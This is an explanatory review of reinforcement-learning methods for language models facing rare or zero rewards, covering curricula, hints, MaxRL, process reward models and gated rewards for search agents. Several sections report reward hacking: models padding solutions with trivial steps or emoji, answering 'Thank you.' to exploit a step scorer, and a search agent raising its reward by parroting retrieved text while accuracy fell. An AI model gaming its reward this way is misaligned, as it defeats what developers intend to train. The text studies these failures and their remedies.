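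| Success rate | All eight wrong | All eight right | Groups that teach something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99.2% |
| 1 in 10 | 43% | almost never | 57% |
| 1 in 100 | 92% | almost never | 1 in 13 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.2% | almost never | 1 in 125 |
| 0 | 100% | never | none |

Larger groups don't much reduce the number of attempts needed to get a right answer to a hard problem. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, about one in 16 groups of 64 contains a right answer, but each group takes eight times as many attempts as a group of eight.

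### Discarding silent groups

The training system in *DAPO* (2025) uses *dynamic sampling*, which discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and keeps drawing new problems until every group in the batch has both right and wrong answers. Training reached the same performance sooner with this filter, but generating the extra answers takes computing time. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), which describes a model for school mathematics, reports generating up to three to nine times as many answers per batch.

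The filter keeps each batch full of useful groups, but the model still learns nothing from the hard problems it removes. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that filtering biases training towards problems of medium difficulty, and proposes giving harder problems more attempts instead. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, a model needs about 693 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, and extra attempts don't help if the success rate is zero.

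*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) finds another side effect of the filter when a hard problem gets through. A right answer to such a problem almost always belongs to a mixed group, so the filter hardly changes the average advantage of right answers. A wrong answer usually belongs to a group of failures, where its advantage is zero, and the filter removes those zeros from the average. With groups of eight and a success rate of 1 in 100, this makes the average penalty for a wrong answer about 15 times as large. The paper concludes that the model learns more to avoid the wrong answers it happened to write than to repeat the right ones. Within any one group, though, the advantages still add up to zero, so the imbalance appears only in averages per answer.

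No number of failed attempts can show that a model's success rate on a problem is exactly zero. *LatentRevise* (2026) calls a problem *zero-hit* if none of the model's sampled answers passes the check, so the label depends on how many answers are sampled. A model with a success rate of 1 in 100 has a 53 percent chance of failing 64 times in a row. Some zero-hit problems are therefore ones the model would solve with more attempts.

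### Four methods on a star graph

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested several remedies on a puzzle that the model failed throughout training. The puzzle uses a star graph, in which several branches lead out from a central node. The model reads a list of the connections and must write the path from the centre to the end of a given branch. With three branches and paths of three nodes, the answer might be 4, 2, 7. The puzzle needs no outside knowledge, and researchers can make it harder by adding branches or lengthening them.

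The main test used ten branches with paths of ten nodes. A model that could copy a branch without mistakes and chose one at random would succeed in one of ten attempts on average. The study's model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never succeeded, so choosing the right branch can't have been its only difficulty.

The researchers trained it with four methods:

- **Dr. GRPO** used only the outcome reward, with groups of five answers.
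- **VinePPO** gave each step of an answer its own advantage.
- **Progress rewards** did the same, but a helper model's success determined the value of each step.
- **Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning** rewarded the model for getting at least one of several attempts right, which should encourage it to vary its answers.

All four methods scored zero on the test graphs. VinePPO and progress rewards make each update about five times slower, so Prakash and Buvanesh trained with them for about five times as long, without success. They wrote their own versions of several methods because no official code was available. All four methods did work on graphs with three branches and paths of three nodes, where the model already succeeded about 20 percent of the time, and VinePPO needed fewer updates there than Dr. GRPO.

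### Why the step rewards vanished

VinePPO can find useful differences between the steps of a single answer. It has the model finish the answer several times from before and after each step, and the study used three continuations from each point. If one of the three continuations from before a step succeeds and two of the three from after it succeed, the step has an advantage of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The model can therefore learn from a good step even if the rest of the answer was wrong.

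Like a dense reward, VinePPO scores every step, but it computes those scores from final outcomes. If every continuation fails, each step has an advantage of 0 − 0 = 0.

Progress rewards, introduced in a 2025 paper by Setlur and colleagues, replace the model's own continuations with those of a helper, called the *prover*, and add the resulting step advantages to the outcome advantage. Prakash and Buvanesh note that the method substantially improved sample efficiency in the original work, and describe it as particularly effective on hard problems. Their own result doesn't contradict this, because the earlier work assumed that some attempts would succeed. The standard helper, which is the original model with the best of four attempts, also failed on the large star graphs.

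They therefore tried two stronger helpers. The first, trained on graphs with five branches and paths of five nodes, solved about 65 percent of the large graphs. The second, trained on a mixture of both sizes, solved about 85 percent. The step advantages were now non-zero about 50 and 60 percent of the time, but the model still scored zero. Its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words.

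Prakash and Buvanesh think the helpers solved the puzzle too differently from the model in training. The helpers may also have been too strong. A helper that can recover from any mistake gives good and bad steps the same value, and these helpers also had four attempts, with only the best one counted. If each attempt succeeds independently 65 percent of the time, at least one of four succeeds 98 percent of the time.

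Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning failed for another reason. It does update the model on failed answers, and the weights on these updates become very large when nearly every attempt fails. The updates make the failed answers less likely but don't indicate which answers would be better. The model also began to repeat the same characters, as before. A stronger penalty for departing from the original model kept training stable, but the score stayed at zero.

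### Which easier graphs helped

Prakash and Buvanesh then went back to Dr. GRPO and changed only the training problems, adding easier graphs in equal proportion to the large ones:

| Easier graphs in the mixture | Did the model learn the large graphs? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| 5 branches, paths of 5 nodes | Yes |
| 2 branches, paths of 5 nodes | No |
| 5 branches, paths of 2 nodes | No |
| All three kinds | Yes |

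When the easy graphs had two branches, the model often explored only two before answering, even on graphs with ten. When the easy graphs had paths of two nodes, the model could look up the answer in the list of connections, so it never learned to go back and try another branch. In both cases the average training reward stalled at about 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the mixture and none of the hard half.

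The graphs with five branches and paths of five nodes required the same procedure as the large ones. The model had to follow a branch to its end without mistakes, check whether it was the right one, and return to the centre if it wasn't. The first helper solved about 65 percent of the large graphs after training only on smaller ones, which confirms that this skill transfers. In the mixture, practice on the smaller graphs could therefore raise the model's success rate on the large ones until they began to produce useful groups, so the model didn't have to wait for a lucky success on a large graph.

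It is hard to predict which easier problems will have this effect. Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including every available level of difficulty, because the two unhelpful kinds of graph did no harm when the helpful kind was also present. They tested one kind of puzzle and one small model, and they leave open whether the result extends to mathematics or programming.

### Maths problems and ray interference

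Qu and colleagues found nearly the opposite with maths problems. They collected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts each, then trained it on these problems alone or together with easier ones. The three rows below the untrained model's show the results of training without any help. In the last three, the model also practised on versions of the hard problems that included the beginning of a known solution. AIME 2025 is a maths competition for high-school students.

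| Training problems | Hard problems, success per attempt | Hard problems solved within 16 attempts | AIME 2025, success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
| Hard only | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% |
| 256 hard, about 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% |
| Hard, with partial solutions | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% |
| The same, plus 256 easy | 14.3% | 38.9% | 58.8% |
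| The same, plus about 1,000 easy | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% |

Without partial solutions, adding easy problems raised the AIME score but reduced the success rate on the hard problems. Qu and colleagues attribute this to *ray interference*, a tendency of policy gradient learners to keep improving where they already receive rewards.

This tendency arises because the gradient is small for problems the model rarely solves. Suppose one parameter controls the success rate p on each problem through the logistic rule, as in a single cell of the corridor. The gradient is then p(1 − p), which is 0.21 for a problem with a success rate of 30 percent and 0.005 for one with a success rate of 0.5 percent, a ratio of 42. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which reduces this ratio to about 6.5.

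All problems share one network, so as training makes the model more likely to use methods that work on easy problems, the model may stop sampling the unusual approach that a hard problem needs. If each problem had its own parameter, the hard one would still improve at its own pace.

Qu and colleagues tested this with only two problems, one easy and one hard. Training on the hard problem alone often brought no reward until a chance success, after which the model learned quickly. Adding an unrelated easy problem made learning the hard one much slower. The effect of adding a closely related easy problem is less clear. According to the paper's text, it slightly sped up learning, but according to a figure caption, learning took many more steps than with the hard problem alone. The model's initial success rates on the two easy problems were similar, so their different effects probably come from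 what the model learned from each.

### More randomness and more attempts

Qu and colleagues also tried to make the model explore more by adding an *entropy bonus*, which rewards it for spreading its probability over many possible next tokens. The model's choices became increasingly random, but it could solve about the same share of hard problems as with ordinary training. Allowing larger updates after rare successes had much the same effect. Choosing each token more randomly rarely produces a new approach to a problem, just as choosing each move at random rarely takes the diver across Deep Sea.

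Another idea is to optimise *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, this is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is zero for every k when p = 0. Qu and colleagues found that increasing k consistently made the results worse. They explain that when a right answer appears, a pass@k objective shares some of the credit with the wrong answers in its group to encourage variety. This reduces the difference in reward that the model needs to learn from.

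### Starting from part of a solution

POPE (*privileged on-policy exploration*) gives the model the opening of a human solution. For each hard problem, the researchers try openings of several lengths and choose the shortest one from which the untrained model succeeds at least once. The model then practises on equal numbers of problems with and without this help. A similar method solved Montezuma's Revenge by training from positions along a recorded game and gradually moving the start back, whereas POPE uses the same opening for each problem throughout training.

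The partial solutions raised success on the unaided hard problems from 13.6 to 15.5 percent per attempt, and from 32.9 to 42.5 percent within 16 attempts. The gain was much larger in the mixture with about 1,000 easy problems, where success per attempt rose from 2.2 to 14.0 percent. Training the model to copy full human solutions reached only 2.0 percent. Qu and colleagues suggest this is because human solutions are written in a style too different from the model's own reasoning.

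The researchers think practice with help improves performance without it because the model often goes back over the given steps while it works, so it learns to succeed from points it might also reach unaided. To test this, they told the model to continue without repeating or mentioning the given steps. It then solved more problems with help and fewer without it, which is consistent with their explanation.

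This transfer can fail in smaller models. Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) report in *Off-Context GRPO* that training with hints did worse than ordinary GRPO in models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They point out that such training optimises success with the hint, which is a different task from succeeding without it. To correct for this, they weight each answer by how likely the model would have been to write it without the hint.

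The correction shows how hard it is to stay faithful to the original task when success is extremely rare. If p is the success rate without the hint and q the success rate with it, the correction multiplies the average credit for a right answer by p/q. With p = 0.001 and q = 0.5, that is 0.002, and as p approaches zero, so does the credit. A full correction would therefore remove the credit that makes hints useful on a problem the model can't solve alone. The actual method applies the correction to single tokens, which makes it milder, and it improved on ordinary GRPO by an average of 3.9 percentage points on standard maths tests.

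### Why the two studies disagree

The most important difference between the studies is probably the starting success rate. Training on the large star graphs alone never produced a success, so adding easier graphs could not slow learning. On the hard maths problems, the untrained model succeeded in 0.57 percent of attempts. At that rate, 128 attempts at a problem would all fail about half the time. In training, about one in 22 groups of eight attempts would contain a right answer. That was enough for the model to learn from the hard problems alone, so the easy problems competed with training that already worked.

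How the easy problem relates to the hard one also matters. Small and large star graphs require the same procedure, while two maths problems may have little in common beyond the format of the answer. In both studies, the choice of easy problem affected learning. On the star graph, models learned the wrong procedure from short branches, and in maths, the unrelated problem slowed learning more than the related one.

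The amount of practice on hard problems may be a third factor. In the mixture with about 1,000 easy problems, only a fifth of the problems were hard. If every model trained for the same number of updates, the model trained on this mixture made far fewer attempts at the hard problems.

Later results suggest that easier problems can also help in mathematics. *Question Begets Question* (2026) trained a model on new problems derived from ones that it solved often but not reliably. The model then succeeded in 5.3 percent of attempts at 499 other problems, which it had failed in every sampled attempt before training. Some of this gain may come from selection, since the untrained model might also have had a few successes in a fresh set of attempts. Deriving problems from the model's hardest failures instead led to a lower score, 11.4 percent compared with 16.5 percent.

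The order of the problems can help too. On logic puzzles, *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found an average accuracy of 44.8 percent after training on puzzles with two or three characters and then on ones with four or five, compared with 41.2 percent after training on a random mixture and 31.0 percent for the untrained model. But the amount of transfer depends on the task. *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (2026) found that transfer from the hardest problems to easier ones was strong for Sudoku but much weaker for a set of maths problems and a set of programming problems.

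### Rewriting the problem

A designer who has no suitable easier problems can make a hard one easier by changing its format. In *Cog-DRIFT*, Chen, Prasad and colleagues (2026) started with problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 64 times in a row. A language model rewrote each one to include four or ten possible answers, or part of the answer, such as "1__" for 101. The correct answer stayed the same, and Qwen had to write out its value instead of choosing a letter.

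With four options, the model succeeded 33.8 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. At that rate, about 96 percent of groups of eight answers include both right and wrong ones. Each problem starts in the four-option format and moves to the next harder format when the model gets at least half of its attempts right, until it reaches the original version.

After this training, Qwen solved 10.1 percent of the hard problems in their original form, and Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, another small model, solved 8.6 percent. Neither had solved any before. The method can therefore work when the original problem never produces a reward, as long as the easier formats do and what the model learns from them carries over to the original. Many of the early rewards must come from lucky guesses, but guesses are less likely to succeed in the later formats.

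Ordinary GRPO on the original problems left Llama at zero, as expected, but raised Qwen to 6.4 percent. Chen and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have occasionally succeeded, or that it belongs to a family of models that can improve even with uninformative rewards. Their reward also included up to 0.2 for putting the answer in the required format, so a group of wrong answers could still have non-zero advantages, although these would favour better formatting rather than better mathematics.

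The study also found that many of the unsolved problems were defective. Some were incomplete or referred to missing figures, and others had a wrong recorded answer. The researchers kept only the problems on which a much stronger model, GPT-5.4, reached the recorded answer in most of its attempts, which reduced the set from 8,922 to 958. This filter probably also removed some sound problems that were too hard for GPT-5.4. Even so, a developer whose model never solves a problem should first check that the problem has a solution.

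### Giving rare successes more weight

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces MaxRL, which changes the training objective instead of the problems. Ordinary training maximises the average of p, the success rate on each problem, while MaxRL aims to maximise the average of log p. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so a problem with a success rate of 1 in 100 gets 50 times the weight of one with a success rate of 1 in 2.

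In practice, the program uses the group's mean score as its estimate of p and divides the ordinary advantages by it. If one of eight answers is right, the mean is 1/8 and the advantages become eight times as large. If none is right, the program makes no update. MaxRL therefore has no effect until the first success, just like a larger bonus at the end of the corridor.

The method can still be useful when success is rare. On 17 × 17 mazes, MaxRL with 16 attempts per maze did better than GRPO with 128. The researchers first trained the model briefly on example solutions so that its success rate would not start at zero. During later training on maths problems, MaxRL also produced at least one right answer for more problems than GRPO did.

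Log p combines the pass@k objectives for all k ≥ 1. The poor results of pass@k training in POPE are therefore a reason to be cautious about using MaxRL on similarly hard problems.

### Learning from failures alone

Some newer methods try to extract information from the failures themselves. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, found that before a model first solves a problem, its wrong answers tend to be more uncertain near the beginning, meaning that the model spreads its probability over more possible tokens there. Their method, NAPO, gives the answers in an all-wrong group different negative advantages, with the largest penalties for those that were most uncertain early on. The idea is that the model's answer is easiest to change where the model was still uncertain.

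When every answer is wrong, NAPO still updates the model, but only to make those answers less likely. The probability moves to other answers, most of which are also wrong. This can help if a right answer is close to what the model already writes, but the update doesn't identify that answer.

The reported gains are modest. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 10.0 percentage points on AIME 2024 and 6.6 on AIME 2025, but each competition has only 30 problems, so these are gains of three problems and two problems. The sudden first successes may also be partly chance. In one training run, about 120 problems went from unsolved to solved, while 116 went from solved to unsolved. Problems with very low success rates would switch between solved and unsolved in both directions even if the model learned nothing.

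### New abilities or sharper old ones

Researchers disagree about whether outcome rewards give a model new abilities or only make it more likely to use abilities it already has, an effect they call *sharpening*. According to Chen and colleagues, some studies find that training on outcome rewards improves success on a single attempt without increasing the number of problems the model can solve in many attempts, while others find that a model can combine existing skills into new ones.

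MaxRL's tests support part of the first view. After GRPO training, the model solved a smaller share of problems when given many attempts, so its answers had become less varied. But MaxRL raised that share above the original model's in seven of eight comparisons, which suggests that the loss comes from GRPO's objective and not from outcome rewards in general. Cog-DRIFT also increased the share solved within 128 attempts, but the gain on each AIME test was 3.33 points, or one problem.

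Sharpening can't help a model that has no chance of writing a right answer, because there is nothing to make more likely. The star graphs are better evidence for new combinations of skills. The model went from no successes to solving the large graphs without being shown a solution. Someone who favours sharpening could rightly point out that the correct path always had some tiny probability. As Chen and colleagues note, even an untrained network would eventually write the right answer by chance. But a learner with five attempts per graph could not have found it that way, and needed the smaller graphs to make the first success likely enough to occur.

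## Language models paid for partial progress

Another way to help a model that never finds a right answer is to reward parts of its wrong ones. Suppose a program scores each step of a solution from 0 to 1, and the model's reward is the sum. Five sound steps at 0.8 each earn 4. If the model adds ten trivial steps at 0.9 each, such as restating the question, the total rises to 13. A correct final answer adds only 1, so the padding adds nine times as much reward.

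The scores usually come from a *process reward model*, a second language model that developers train on examples of good and bad steps. People can label these steps by hand, but that is expensive, so some developers have another model finish the solution several times from each step. The step is labeled correct if any of these attempts reaches the right answer. These labels don't separate useful steps from pointless ones. If the other model succeeds 30 percent of the time from a given point, there is a 94 percent chance that at least one of eight attempts will succeed. A step that only restates the question hardly changes those odds, so it will usually be labeled correct.

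### A solution made of padding

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested process rewards with automatic labels of this kind in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on maths questions. A correct answer earned a reward of 5, and each step also earned its process score. The table shows how many problems the model then solved on MATH, a standard test.

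| Reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 24.9% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% |
| Plus a learned score for the whole solution | 30.6% |
| Plus process scores | 11.2% (after the first of five passes through the data) |
| Plus clipped process scores (Clip) | 30.3% |
| Plus differences between process scores (Delta) | 30.7% |
| Plus both remedies | 31.4% |

The learned score for the whole solution made no difference, probably because the training program could already check the answer exactly. The process scores did serious damage. The model wrote more and more steps, until many were a single word or an emoji. One solution had a return of 146. The process reward model gave the nonsense near its end low scores, between 0.12 and 0.20, but these still raised the return because the step scores were added together.

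Averaging the scores doesn't solve this. In the opening example, the padding raises the average from 0.80 to 0.87. A per-step penalty works only if it exceeds the score of a trivial step, and then it also discourages useful steps. Gao and colleagues found that both fixes could still favour padded solutions over correct ones.

### Clipping and subtracting

Their first remedy, Clip, sets a threshold η and gives each step

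min(score − η, 0)

With η = 0.85, a sound step scored 0.8 gets −0.05 and a trivial step scored 0.9 gets 0. The five sound steps total −0.25 whether or not the model adds trivial steps. No extra step can raise the total, so the model can improve its process reward only by avoiding bad steps.

Delta rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last gets no reward from Delta because the reward for a correct answer already covers it. If the first three steps of a four-step solution have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, their rewards are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. These rewards add up to 0.9 from the first step onwards, 0.8 from the second and 0.6 from the third. The sum telescopes, like the shaping rewards that stopped the bicycle's laps. The return for each step before the last is therefore its own score plus the reward for the answer,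 however many steps follow.

However, Delta is not potential-based shaping and can change the optimal policy, because the total reward still includes the first step's score. If a correct answer earns 5, raising that score by 0.5 increases the expected total as much as raising the chance of a correct answer by 10 percentage points.

Delta also leaves a small incentive to put off finishing. An extra step reduces the previous step's reward by the amount of its own reward, so the solution's total stays the same. But the learner credits each step only with the rewards from that step onwards, which leaves out the reduction, so an extra step appears to bring more reward than finishing. Clipping the scores first removes this incentive because no clipped score is above 0. This may be why combining clipping with Delta worked best, though the differences are small.

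Gao and colleagues tried the combination on six models. It raised the MATH scores of five by at most 0.9 points compared with rewarding only correct answers. When the models sampled their answers at random instead of always choosing the most likely token, the combination raised all six scores, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The two remedies thus prevented the damage, but adding process scores to a reward for correct answers helped only a little.

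### The weakest step

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) values a solution by its lowest step score instead of the sum of its step scores. In the opening example, the lowest score is 0.8 with or without the padding. Every step up to and including the weakest gets that lowest score as its return, and later steps get 0.

In practice, they multiply each score by a weight that falls steeply as the score rises, then add the results. With their settings, padding raises the opening example's total slightly, from 0.80 to 0.84, but the total can never exceed the highest single score.

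Their process reward model learned from steps people had labelled. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the summed scores, training collapsed at the 25th update. The model's average on five maths tests fell to about 30, compared with 39.5 before training. Opening remarks about how to approach a problem scored higher than attempts to solve it, so training on the sum favoured solutions that contained only such remarks.

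Training worked with the minimum. The table gives the average score on the five tests for three models. The last row shows results from training that combined process scores on every problem with a correct-answer reward on a tenth of them.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 33.5 | 38.6 | 39.5 |
| Correct answers only | 40.6 | 43.8 | 48.3 |
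| Process scores only | 40.3 | 45.6 | 48.3 |
| Process scores, plus some correct answers | 43.3 | 47.6 | 53.3 |

(The paper prints 49.3 for process scores alone on the last model, but the five results it lists average 48.3.)

Process scores alone therefore did about as well as checking every answer, and on one test they reached the same accuracy in about 30 percent of the training steps. Combining the two did best on all three models. But 4.5 points of its 5-point lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B come from AMC23, a test with only 40 problems. Its leads on the other two models, 2.7 and 3.8 points, are spread more evenly across tests.

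Taking the minimum step score removes nearly all the reward for padding, but a model can still score well by writing almost nothing. At about the 270th update, the model trained on process scores alone began to answer with "Thank you." or nothing at all. The process reward model scores each line without information about whether anything follows, so a harmless line gets a high score, and if it is the only line, that score is also the minimum. Every run with process scores alone eventually failed this way. Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems was enough to prevent it.

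Rewards for correct answers can fail too. In one run with doubled process scores, the model began writing long, repetitive solutions that the checking program still marked as correct. Training collapsed within five updates.

### Rules instead of judges

DeepSeek trained R1 on reasoning tasks without process reward models, which score individual steps, or learned reward models for whole answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the model being trained learns to exploit such reward models in large-scale training, and that retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes two more reasons against process reward models from DeepSeek's account of its failed attempts. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.

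DeepSeek used fixed rules to check answers instead. With these rewards, the score of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first version of the model, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the AIME 2024 maths competition. Process rewards were unnecessary here, but the model could already solve some problems before this training. DeepSeek used groups of 16 answers per problem. If the model solves a problem 15.6 percent of the time, about 93 percent of such groups contain at least one right answer. The result therefore doesn't show what to do about problems the model never solves.

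The rules also included a *format reward* for putting the reasoning between set markers, weighted equally with the accuracy reward. A model can earn it only once per answer. When every answer in a group has the right format, the bonus raises all their rewards equally and doesn't affect the advantages. A format reward can therefore teach the format without giving the model a reason to keep collecting it. *StepSearch* (2025), which trains models to use a search engine, strictly requires the format instead of giving a bonus for it.

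DeepSeek later added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, because the model had been mixing English and Chinese. The added reward slightly lowered the model's performance but, like the penalty for fuel use in a car's reward, it reflects something people want.

A bonus for short answers needs more care, because it can also reward quick wrong guesses. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) solves this for a model that can try several times by rewarding speed only when the answer is right. A right answer on turn t earns γᵗ, and a wrong one earns 0. With γ = 0.9, a right answer earns 0.90 on the first turn and 0.73 on the third.

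### A search agent whose reward rose as its accuracy fell

*Correctness gating* makes a bonus depend on a correct answer. It matters more when a reward has many parts, as rewards for agents that use tools often do. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine. The results come from one author's small-scale runs on one or a few graphics processors.

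Verma first rewarded only correct answers, and the agent's progress stalled. It often answered from memory when it should have searched. The next reward was a weighted sum of five parts:

- F1, the overlap between the words of the agent's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1
- a bonus for *grounding*, meaning that the words of the answer appear in the retrieved text
- a penalty for each search
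- a penalty for repeating similar searches
- a penalty for malformed search commands

At step 500, the agent answered 26.8 percent of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000, its training reward had risen to about 0.50, but its accuracy had fallen to 19.9 percent. About 88 percent of its answers were grounded, and it made about one search per question. Training collapsed at step 1,302, when the answers became too long. Verma doubled the length limit, and training collapsed again at step 1,416.

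The agent could collect the grounding bonus by repeating words from a retrieved page and keep the penalties low by searching only once, even if its answer was wrong. Changing the weights would change which wrong answers earned the most, but each part of the reward would still count separately.

Verma's repair was to multiply the other parts by a gate that depends on F1:

reward = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · A

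Here A is the grounding bonus minus the three penalties, and σ is the logistic function. The gate, F1 · σ(F1), is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Three invented answers illustrate the effect:

| Answer | F1 | A | Summed reward | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but well grounded | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Half right, not grounded | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
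| Right and well grounded | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.44 |

The sum ranks the wrong answer above the half-right one, and the gate reverses this.

This gate is more useful than a strict yes-or-no one because it opens partway for a partly right answer. One reason Verma prefers it is that it keeps the reward differentiable, but that doesn't help policy gradient methods, which never differentiate the reward.

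The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes Posterior-GRPO, which applies the same idea to programming and rewards good reasoning only when the finished code runs correctly.

### How strong the evidence for the gate is

Verma tested the design by changing one part at a time:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Reward only F1 | Searched excessively and collapsed; Verma stopped the run at about step 600 |
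| Add the parts without a gate | Kept training, but did worse and declined |
| Keep the gate but remove Clip-Cov, a method for keeping the model's choices varied | Kept training, but erratically, and got worse on questions that need several searches |
| Use a constant gate | The worst of the four, according to Verma |
| Remove grounding | Ran out of memory at about step 618 |
| Remove the search penalty | Paused at about step 250 |
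| Remove the repetition penalty | Not yet run |

The first row has some independent support. *search r1 does the model actually learn to search* (2026), a researcher's blog post, reports that most runs that rewarded only correct answers eventually collapsed. The second row supports gating, but less strongly than the original failure suggests, because the ungated reward didn't cause a collapse this time.

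The final scores are uncertain too. Two evaluations of the same agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8 and 23.1 percent, and Verma hasn't found out why they differ. That gap is larger than the fall in accuracy that exposed the faulty reward. In a separate comparison, Verma's agent averaged 28.2 percent, while a smaller published agent averaged 33.9 percent. The arithmetic of the reward is therefore stronger evidence for gating than these runs are.

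### What gating costs

Gating makes the reward sparse again. If every answer to a question has an F1 of 0, none of them earns the bonus and the model learns nothing from them. A grounding bonus that counts only after a right answer can't help an agent find its first one. Verma warns of this and suggests training on examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier questions.

The gate also removes the penalties from wrong answers, so an agent that makes twenty pointless searches and then answers wrongly receives no penalty. Because F1 only measures word overlap, the gate can open for a wrong answer. For example, "River Seine" has an F1 of 0.5 when the right answer is "River Thames".

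Gating does help with questions the model always gets right, from which it learns nothing under a plain reward for correct answers. Correct answers open the gate, so the bonus and penalties still give a well-grounded answer after one search a higher reward than a lucky one after five. Gating is therefore best for improving how a model reaches correct answers once it already does so fairly often.

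The agent missed some rewards simply because it ran out of turns on questions that needed several searches. Raising the limit to four turns increased accuracy on these questions by about 15 percentage points.

### Partial credit that helped

Several other search agents did learn from rewards for failed attempts. Their designers mostly measured progress against the correct answer or the facts leading to it, instead of asking a model whether a step looked good. They also limited how much reward an agent could gain by repeating itself within an attempt.

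*Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-Grained Search Agent Supervision* (Zhao et al., 2026) uses synthetic questions with a known set of people, places and other entities that lead to each answer. A wrong attempt earns partial credit in proportion to the share of these entities it finds. For example, if all eight attempts at a four-entity question fail, but one finds three entities and the rest find one each, the better attempt gets a positive advantage and the others get negative ones. The agent can't earn more by finding the same entity twice. This method consistently did better than ordinary GRPO on question-answering and research tasks, and the trained agents made fewer tool calls.

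In *Search-P1*, Xia, Xu and colleagues score the path an agent takes, partly by comparing it with a reference path, so that the agent can also learn from failed attempts. They report an average accuracy gain of 7.7 points over existing methods.

*Turn-level Information-Potential Reward Shaping for Search-Augmented LLMs* uses potential-based shaping. The potential is the log-probability that a copy of the model assigns to the correct answer, given what the agent has found so far. If a search raises that probability from 2 to 20 percent, the agent receives a reward of ln 10, or about 2.3. If a misleading search then lowers it back to 2 percent, the agent loses the same amount. A repeated search that leaves the probability unchanged receives no reward. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the method raised the average share of exactly right answers on seven tests by 11.8 percent.

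*IG-Search* (2026) also rewards each search for the information it adds. Its 3-billion-parameter model got 43.0 percent of answers exactly right on seven tests, 1.6 percentage points more than the best competing method that rewards only whole attempts. Training took about 6 percent longer per step.

Another option is to train searching and answering separately, as in *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025). The share of deficient searches fell from 23.4 to 7.0 percent in a 3-billion-parameter model. That model's final accuracy was 8.0 percent higher than with rewards for correct answers alone, and a larger model's was 5.6 percent higher.

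The methods' own developers produced these results, mostly with small models, and the gains aren't directly comparable because the baselines differ. The methods need questions with known answers, and some also need the intermediate facts. A developer training a model to write essays or plan research usually has neither.

Even accurate partial credit can lead a model to favor a method that reliably comes close over one that is sometimes right. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a reward for a calculus problem whose answer is 117. A right answer earns 1, and the common mistake of 118 earns 0.6. The reward also penalizes going in circles and omitting the required format. Suppose one method always gives 118, and another sometimes gives 117 but otherwise earns nothing. The second method has the higher expected reward only if it succeeds more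 than 60 percent of the time. If 118 earned 0.1 instead, the threshold would be 10 percent.
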